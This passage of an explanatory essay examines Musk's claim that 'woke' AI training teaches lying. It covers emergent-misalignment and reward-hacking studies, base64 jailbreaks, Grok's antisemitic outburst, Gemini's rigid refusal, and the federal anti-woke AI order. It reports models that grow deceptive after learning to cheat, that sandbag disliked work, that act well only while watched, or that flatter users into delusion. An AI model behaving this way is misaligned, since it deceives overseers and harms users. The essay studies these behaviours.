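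The experiment has other limits. Its largest model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even in 2024, and the researchers didn't use any of these reward models to train a chatbot. But the result still weakens the tweet's equation of "woke" with lying. Training that rewarded only accuracy could have made a model lean left, so the lean alone isn't evidence that anyone taught it to lie.

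### Whether dishonesty spreads

Some researchers reject the idea of deadly AI altogether. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-authored the White House's AI Bill of Rights, said in 2023 that there was "no science in X risk", meaning the risk of human extinction, as quoted in the Chinook Observer. But experiments have since examined one part of Musk's argument, which is whether bad training in a narrow area changes how a model behaves elsewhere.

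Training a model to do harm in one narrow task can make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with security holes, without any warning. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise clearly unacceptable, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have generalized from its apparent readiness to harm an unsuspecting user.

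Later studies came closer to Musk's concern. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training a model to give wrong advice in a single field, such as health, could have a similar effect, and that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more deceptive in other settings. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

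Musk was right that dishonesty can spread, and he said so before there was much evidence for it. But none of these three experiments trained a model on politically soothing falsehoods. Betley and colleagues used only harmful examples, whereas evasive answers about sex differences are a tiny part of what a commercial chatbot learns from. Patel raised a similar objection in his interview with Musk. He said that most of the computing power in training goes into getting models to solve problems, and that a model can earn rewards there by lying about having solved them. He thought this problem was "more general than politics". The Anthropic experiment suggests that Patel was right, and a company that removed all progressive opinion from its model would still have the problem.

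A model's values could also make it dishonest, even if nobody trained it to lie. If training gives a model strong objections to some kind of work, the model could refuse openly, or it could accept the work, do it badly and not say so. Only the second response would be deceptive, so a developer who punishes every refusal might make the model less honest.

### Ranking one value above human life

Musk's fear that an AI would kill everyone to prevent misgendering assumes that the AI has a goal of minimizing misgendering in the world, rather than a rule against misgendering anyone itself. An AI could follow that rule by saying nothing. Gemini's answer was absurd, but it was evidence of an overly rigid rule, not of such a goal. People could still die if an AI with real responsibilities stuck to a rigid rule in an emergency, which is a good reason to fix such rules.

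It is also doubtful that anyone chose the rule. Grok, Musk's own chatbot, gave nearly the same answer when people asked it the same question. The Daily Dot quotes one reply that it is "never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone", though some users got a more nuanced version. Musk's company didn't want to build a chatbot like that. According to AM 920 The Answer, Musk said the tendency is hard to remove because there is so much woke content on the internet. If he is right, the answer came largely from the pre-training text, and his engineers hadn't managed to train it out.

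Alexander had drawn a more general lesson from ChatGPT's failures in his post of 12 December 2022. OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from producing racist text, but users got it to do so anyway. It would also explain how to hotwire a car if the request was in base 64, a code that turns text into letters and digits. Alexander compared this with a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which had needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve a story-writing model's failure rate. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. At that pace, 30,000 examples would still leave about 3% of the original failures, which is acceptable for a chatbot company but not where a single failure would be a disaster. He also warned that a smarter AI might behave well only while people were watching.

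Alexander thought offensive output mattered because it showed that the leading companies could not control their AIs. He argued that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared that AI would kill them therefore had to "get on the same side right away". In his tweet four days later, Musk treated the work of making AI less racist as the source of the deadly danger. Alexander's argument is the stronger case for alarm because it holds whatever politics a company tries to instil.

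### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

In the Carlson interview, Musk proposed a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as the remedy. He thought this might be the best path to safety because an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). In July 2023, after announcing his company xAI, he added that the AI should be maximally curious. He preferred this to programming morality into it, because then "you have to ask whose morality". He also worried that an AI trained to be good could flip into the opposite.

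Alexander answered him that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the motive and agreed that there was something creepy about building one culture's morality into an AI. But he thought the plan would be bad for people even if it worked. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or learn what it wanted to know about people and then lose interest in them.

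Alexander also doubted that anyone could reliably build a curious AI. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explores jungles and sends probes to Neptune might love discovery, or it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. The second AI could eventually destroy the solar system, because empty space is easier to know completely. Alexander also addressed the concern that training an AI to be good could flip it into the opposite. He noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it had never started praising Hitler. If flipping were a real danger, a curious AI could flip too. He preferred an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

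Patel pressed Musk on the same weakness in 2026. He said Soviet and Nazi physicists sought the truth about physics, and that didn't make them safe to empower. Musk replied that scientists stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it, and that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that people mostly want truth because it helps them get other things they want. This supports Patel's point, because knowing more makes an AI better at pursuing its goals, whatever they are.

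An AI can also know the truth and not tell it. Musk's answer to cheating in training was that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel objected that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done, and Musk conceded that humans fool other humans all the time. His more practical suggestion was to build tools for looking inside a model and tracing where a mistake or an attempt to deceive began, and he praised Anthropic for its work on this. Good enough tools could show whether a chatbot that denies a difference in average height is mistaken or lying, by comparing its answer with the information inside the model.

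## From the tweet to a rival company and federal policy

Musk's tweet of 16 December 2022 seems to have drawn little attention from journalists at first. Bernard left it out when he wrote about Musk, ChatGPT and safety eighteen days later. Most articles quoting it date from the end of February 2023 or later, after the technology news site The Information reported that Musk was recruiting researchers for a laboratory to compete with OpenAI. Reporters then had to explain why he wanted one, and the tweet was short and quotable.

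According to Prakash, Musk had picked Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead the project. Musk confirmed no details, but on 28 February he tweeted a meme about "based" AI. *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’* (Daniel, 2023) describes the meme as a fight between King Kong and Godzilla in which based AI scares off woke AI. Perrigo adds that based AI also swept away "Closed AI", and that the new venture's rumoured name was BasedAI.

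Perrigo says "based" began as hip-hop slang for being true to oneself, and right-wing communities online now use it to praise people who voice controversial opinions. A chatbot could be based in this sense and still get its facts wrong, so the name referred to something other than truthfulness. Daniel traces the word to "based in fact", which would suit Musk's argument better, but Perrigo's account is the usual one.

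### Reactions in early 2023

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had taken a similar position before Musk did. On 3 December 2022 he tweeted that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship were all the same thing, as Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen’s bad AI take* records. Andreessen went further than Musk could, because Musk feared powerful AI and wanted the government to oversee it, which on Andreessen's view would also be censorship.

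Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's work on AI ethics until Musk fired her, told Perrigo that Musk was undermining the work of making these products better and that his intent was "purely ideological and political". She may have been right about his motives, but that wouldn't make his criticism false. She also warned against assuming that Musk would do what he said, but in this case he did, founding his company, xAI, that month.

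Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argued against Musk's complaint about closed AI. He called it "ludicrous" to think that giving more people AI they cannot control would fix the dangers of uncontrolled AI. His argument doesn't address the claim that woke training is training to lie.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, told ABC News that Musk was correct that unsolved problems with truthfulness and reliability pose a risk for AI safety. But he said that tying these problems to political correctness might be a mistake, because it makes the speaker less credible on the question of truth. The later experiments in which models learned to deceive by cheating on programming tasks support Marcus's view, since politics played no part in them.

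Two other critics spoke to the Daily Beast for *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*. Tanya Goodin, an AI ethicist, thought that calling ChatGPT woke was harmful because it suggested that the program was sentient. That isn't a strong objection, because something can be biased without having opinions, as a bathroom scale can. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs Unanimous AI, said that the training text favours today's prevailing culture over that of the past because fewer digital documents survive from, say, the 1950s. This could explain ChatGPT's answers about gender roles, but not why it would praise Biden and refuse to praise Trump.

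Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, worried more about Musk's remedy. He feared that AI would split into political camps, as news and social media had. In Daniel's report, he asked companies to disclose what data they used, who their engineers were and how they tested their products.

### What OpenAI's president conceded

In March 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, gave Musk's side its best evidence so far when he told The Information, "We made a mistake." He said that the system "did not reflect the values we intended to be in there", that OpenAI had been too slow to fix this, and that it was "a legitimate criticism of us" (Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke'* has the longer quotations). He also thought OpenAI should have moved faster to let users customise the chatbot's behaviour. He repeated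 at the South by Southwest conference in Austin that people "were right to criticize us", according to Business Insider.

Brockman did not concede that OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to lean left. If the system failed to reflect the values its makers intended, the lean was a failure of control, which is closer to Scott Alexander's complaint in December than to Musk's. Brockman also did not accept that ChatGPT was lying or that the problem was deadly, and he still thought there were some things an AI should never do.

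He said he wanted ChatGPT's default personality to treat all sides equally, but that this was "hard to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something staff can apply and test. Equal treatment could mean writing equally warm poems about two politicians. It could also mean holding both parties' claims to the same standard of evidence, which will sometimes lead to answers that favour one party.

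### Musk's other complaint

Musk also objected to OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a business, and press coverage often conflated the two complaints. He had raised this one first, when he paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data earlier in December 2022. He asked then about governance and revenue and didn't mention wokeness. In a February 2023 tweet, reprinted in Business Today's *Open AI co-founder responds to Elon Musk slamming ChatGPT* (2023), he called OpenAI a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

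Musk took this complaint to court, suing OpenAI and Altman and alleging, as TechRadar puts it, that they had misled him when he gave money to help found the organization. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether they had misled him or any question about the values in ChatGPT.

### Grok as a test of the tweet

Musk's complaint about AI's values led to a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, which he announced in April 2023, as Fortune reported. He described it to Tucker Carlson as a "maximum truth-seeking" AI. By November it had become Grok, which he introduced as "based & loves sarcasm", adding that he had no idea who could have guided it that way (Fortune (2023)). xAI released Grok to paying subscribers of X, formerly Twitter, in early December.

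Grok is a useful test because Musk, its owner, had good reason to avoid the fault he saw in ChatGPT. In the Washington Post article *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*, Oremus describes Grok's first two weeks. When one user asked whether trans women are real women, Grok answered "yes". Others were annoyed that it endorsed diversity programmes. The conservative psychologist Jordan Peterson found it nearly as woke as ChatGPT. David Rozado ran some of his political tests on it and got results broadly similar to ChatGPT's.

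Musk replied to Peterson that the internet, on which xAI had trained Grok, "is overrun with woke nonsense". When a chart of Rozado's results circulated, Musk said that it exaggerated the problem but that xAI was taking immediate action to move Grok "closer to politically neutral". Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did.

Musk's explanation for Grok undermines his accusation against OpenAI. If internet text can make a chatbot lean left against its owner's wishes, then a similar lean in ChatGPT is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. In The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, Peterson blames academic writing for the underlying problem but trusts Musk, unlike OpenAI, not to add a layer of "virtue-signaling". That is possible, but if OpenAI's extra layer caused most of ChatGPT's lean, Rozado should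 have found a large difference between the two chatbots. Grok might also have absorbed some of ChatGPT's answers, which were common online by then.

An anti-vaccine influencer asked Grok why vaccines cause autism and complained when it correctly answered that they don't. His complaint contradicts the tweet's equation of "woke" with lying, because a developer could only have satisfied him by training Grok to say something false.

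A year later, Altman asked Grok who would make the better president, posted its answer in favour of Kamala Harris, and asked which chatbot was supposed to be the left-wing propaganda machine (Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk’s “Anti-Woke” Grok AI*). It was a good joke, but a single screenshot is weak evidence of bias in either Grok or ChatGPT.

The attempts to correct Grok went wrong in 2025. In May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI said that on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions, against company policy, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. By xAI's account, someone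 inside the company had put a chosen political message into the product, as Musk's followers suspected OpenAI of doing.

A few weeks before xAI launched Grok 4 in July, Musk also said that the company would use the model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train* quotes the plan and notes that it would make Musk the judge of what is true. The plan does at least follow from his diagnosis, because if the lean comes from pre-training text, a developer has to change the text or train against it afterwards.

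On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized four days later. It said the cause was an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself, and that the update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its usual values and echo extremist posts in the threads it joined. Separately, a couple of days before the posts, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on the day of the posts.

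As with OpenAI's explanation for its refusals, most of what outsiders know about the cause of the July failure comes from the company. If xAI's account is right, it told Grok to be less inhibited, and Grok went further than the company wanted. Together, the instructions to be willing to offend and to match the tone of other users made Grok agree with whoever was in the thread, including neo-Nazis, rather than making it more truthful.

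xAI has since moved Grok's politics, and has itself been part of SpaceX since February 2026. In the 2026 comparisons, Grok 4.1 came out close to balanced, while Grok 4.3 was less even-handed. So a determined developer can shift a chatbot away from the usual left lean. None of these studies measured whether the shift made Grok more truthful, which is what the tweet would predict.

### The executive order

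On 23 July 2025, fifteen days after the Hitler posts, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) notes that this was the first time the US government had explicitly tried to shape the ideological behaviour of AI.

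The reasoning in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), resembles the tweet's. Its opening section describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes" and as "an existential threat to reliable AI". That threat is to AI's reliability, whereas Musk had called the danger deadly. Trump's order gives three examples without naming any company: a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, one that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and one that answered that a user should not misgender somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The last was the Gemini answer that had alarmed Musk.

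Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

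A ban on intentional bias doesn't obviously cover bias from pre-training text or accidents of fine-tuning, the sources that most of the evidence about ChatGPT points to. A vendor can also meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If a vendor breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

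Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, gave the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. He told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. Agencies that want more can ask about training, system prompts, content filters and bias tests, including tests that compare answers to paired political prompts.

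Vought set no minimum score for models, so a product isn't automatically disqualified if tests find a slant. He also left the words "such as DEI" out of the neutrality principle, so it reads as a ban on any dogma. His guidance doesn't bind national security systems, but he encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

The Department of Energy (2026) was applying the guidance in May 2026 by telling its contracting staff to include the two principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Vought's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

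The case for the order is that a government may insist on accurate products when it spends public money, and Trump's order does not regulate the private market. Brookings objects that it creates a "largely undefined" ideological filter and raises serious First Amendment concerns. The order's weakest part is its definition of DEI, which includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model may need those concepts to accurately answer questions about research on discrimination. Chowdhury most feared that companies would rework their training data to follow the party line, and she cited Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge as an example.

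Musk had no documented part in writing the order. Michigan Public (2025) connects it with David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, and with anger over Google's image generator, which had drawn Black and Asian founding fathers. MarketBeat traces its ideas to the podcasts and social media feeds of Sacks and other venture capitalists. Sacks thanked the conservative activist Chris Rufo, who said he had helped to identify DEI ideologies in the systems' "operating constitutions" (The American Bazaar). Musk favoured the phrase "truth-seeking", but that only weakly links him to the order. When reporters asked xAI about the order, its spokesperson pointed to a general comment praising Trump's AI announcements. The company had announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million days after Grok's posts about Hitler.

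The clearest connection came afterwards, in an interview for Politico's *Can AI solve the problems it creates?*, published on 1 May 2026. Sacks agreed with Musk that teaching an AI to lie is very dangerous, "because then the AI can lie to us about what it's doing". Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'* quotes the remark. This is a better argument than the one in the tweet, because it gives a reason why lying about politics could become a safety problem. But Sacks was less worried than Musk about rogue AI, and thought the biggest danger was that the government would use AI to "surveil us, control us, censor us". That fear is odd, because he had just helped the government use its buying power to influence what chatbots say.

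### "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT"

In January 2026 Musk attacked ChatGPT over a death rather than its politics. Complex reports that he was responding to news of a murder-suicide allegedly linked to heavy use of the chatbot. He called it "diabolical" and wrote that a safe AI must seek the truth and "not pander to delusions". He then shared a post that linked ChatGPT to several deaths and told people not to let their loved ones use it.

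Altman replied that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now complained that it was too relaxed. He said it was "genuinely hard" to protect vulnerable users while keeping the product useful to everyone else.

Musk's two complaints are compatible, since somebody can want a chatbot to write an essay in favour of fossil fuels and also want it to tell a deluded man that he is mistaken. If ChatGPT did encourage a killer's delusions, its answers were untruthful and the result was literally deadly. But the fault would have been agreeing too readily with a user, which has nothing to do with being woke, and OpenAI would have to correct it with more of the fine-tuning and guardrails that critics of "woke AI" had complained about for three years.
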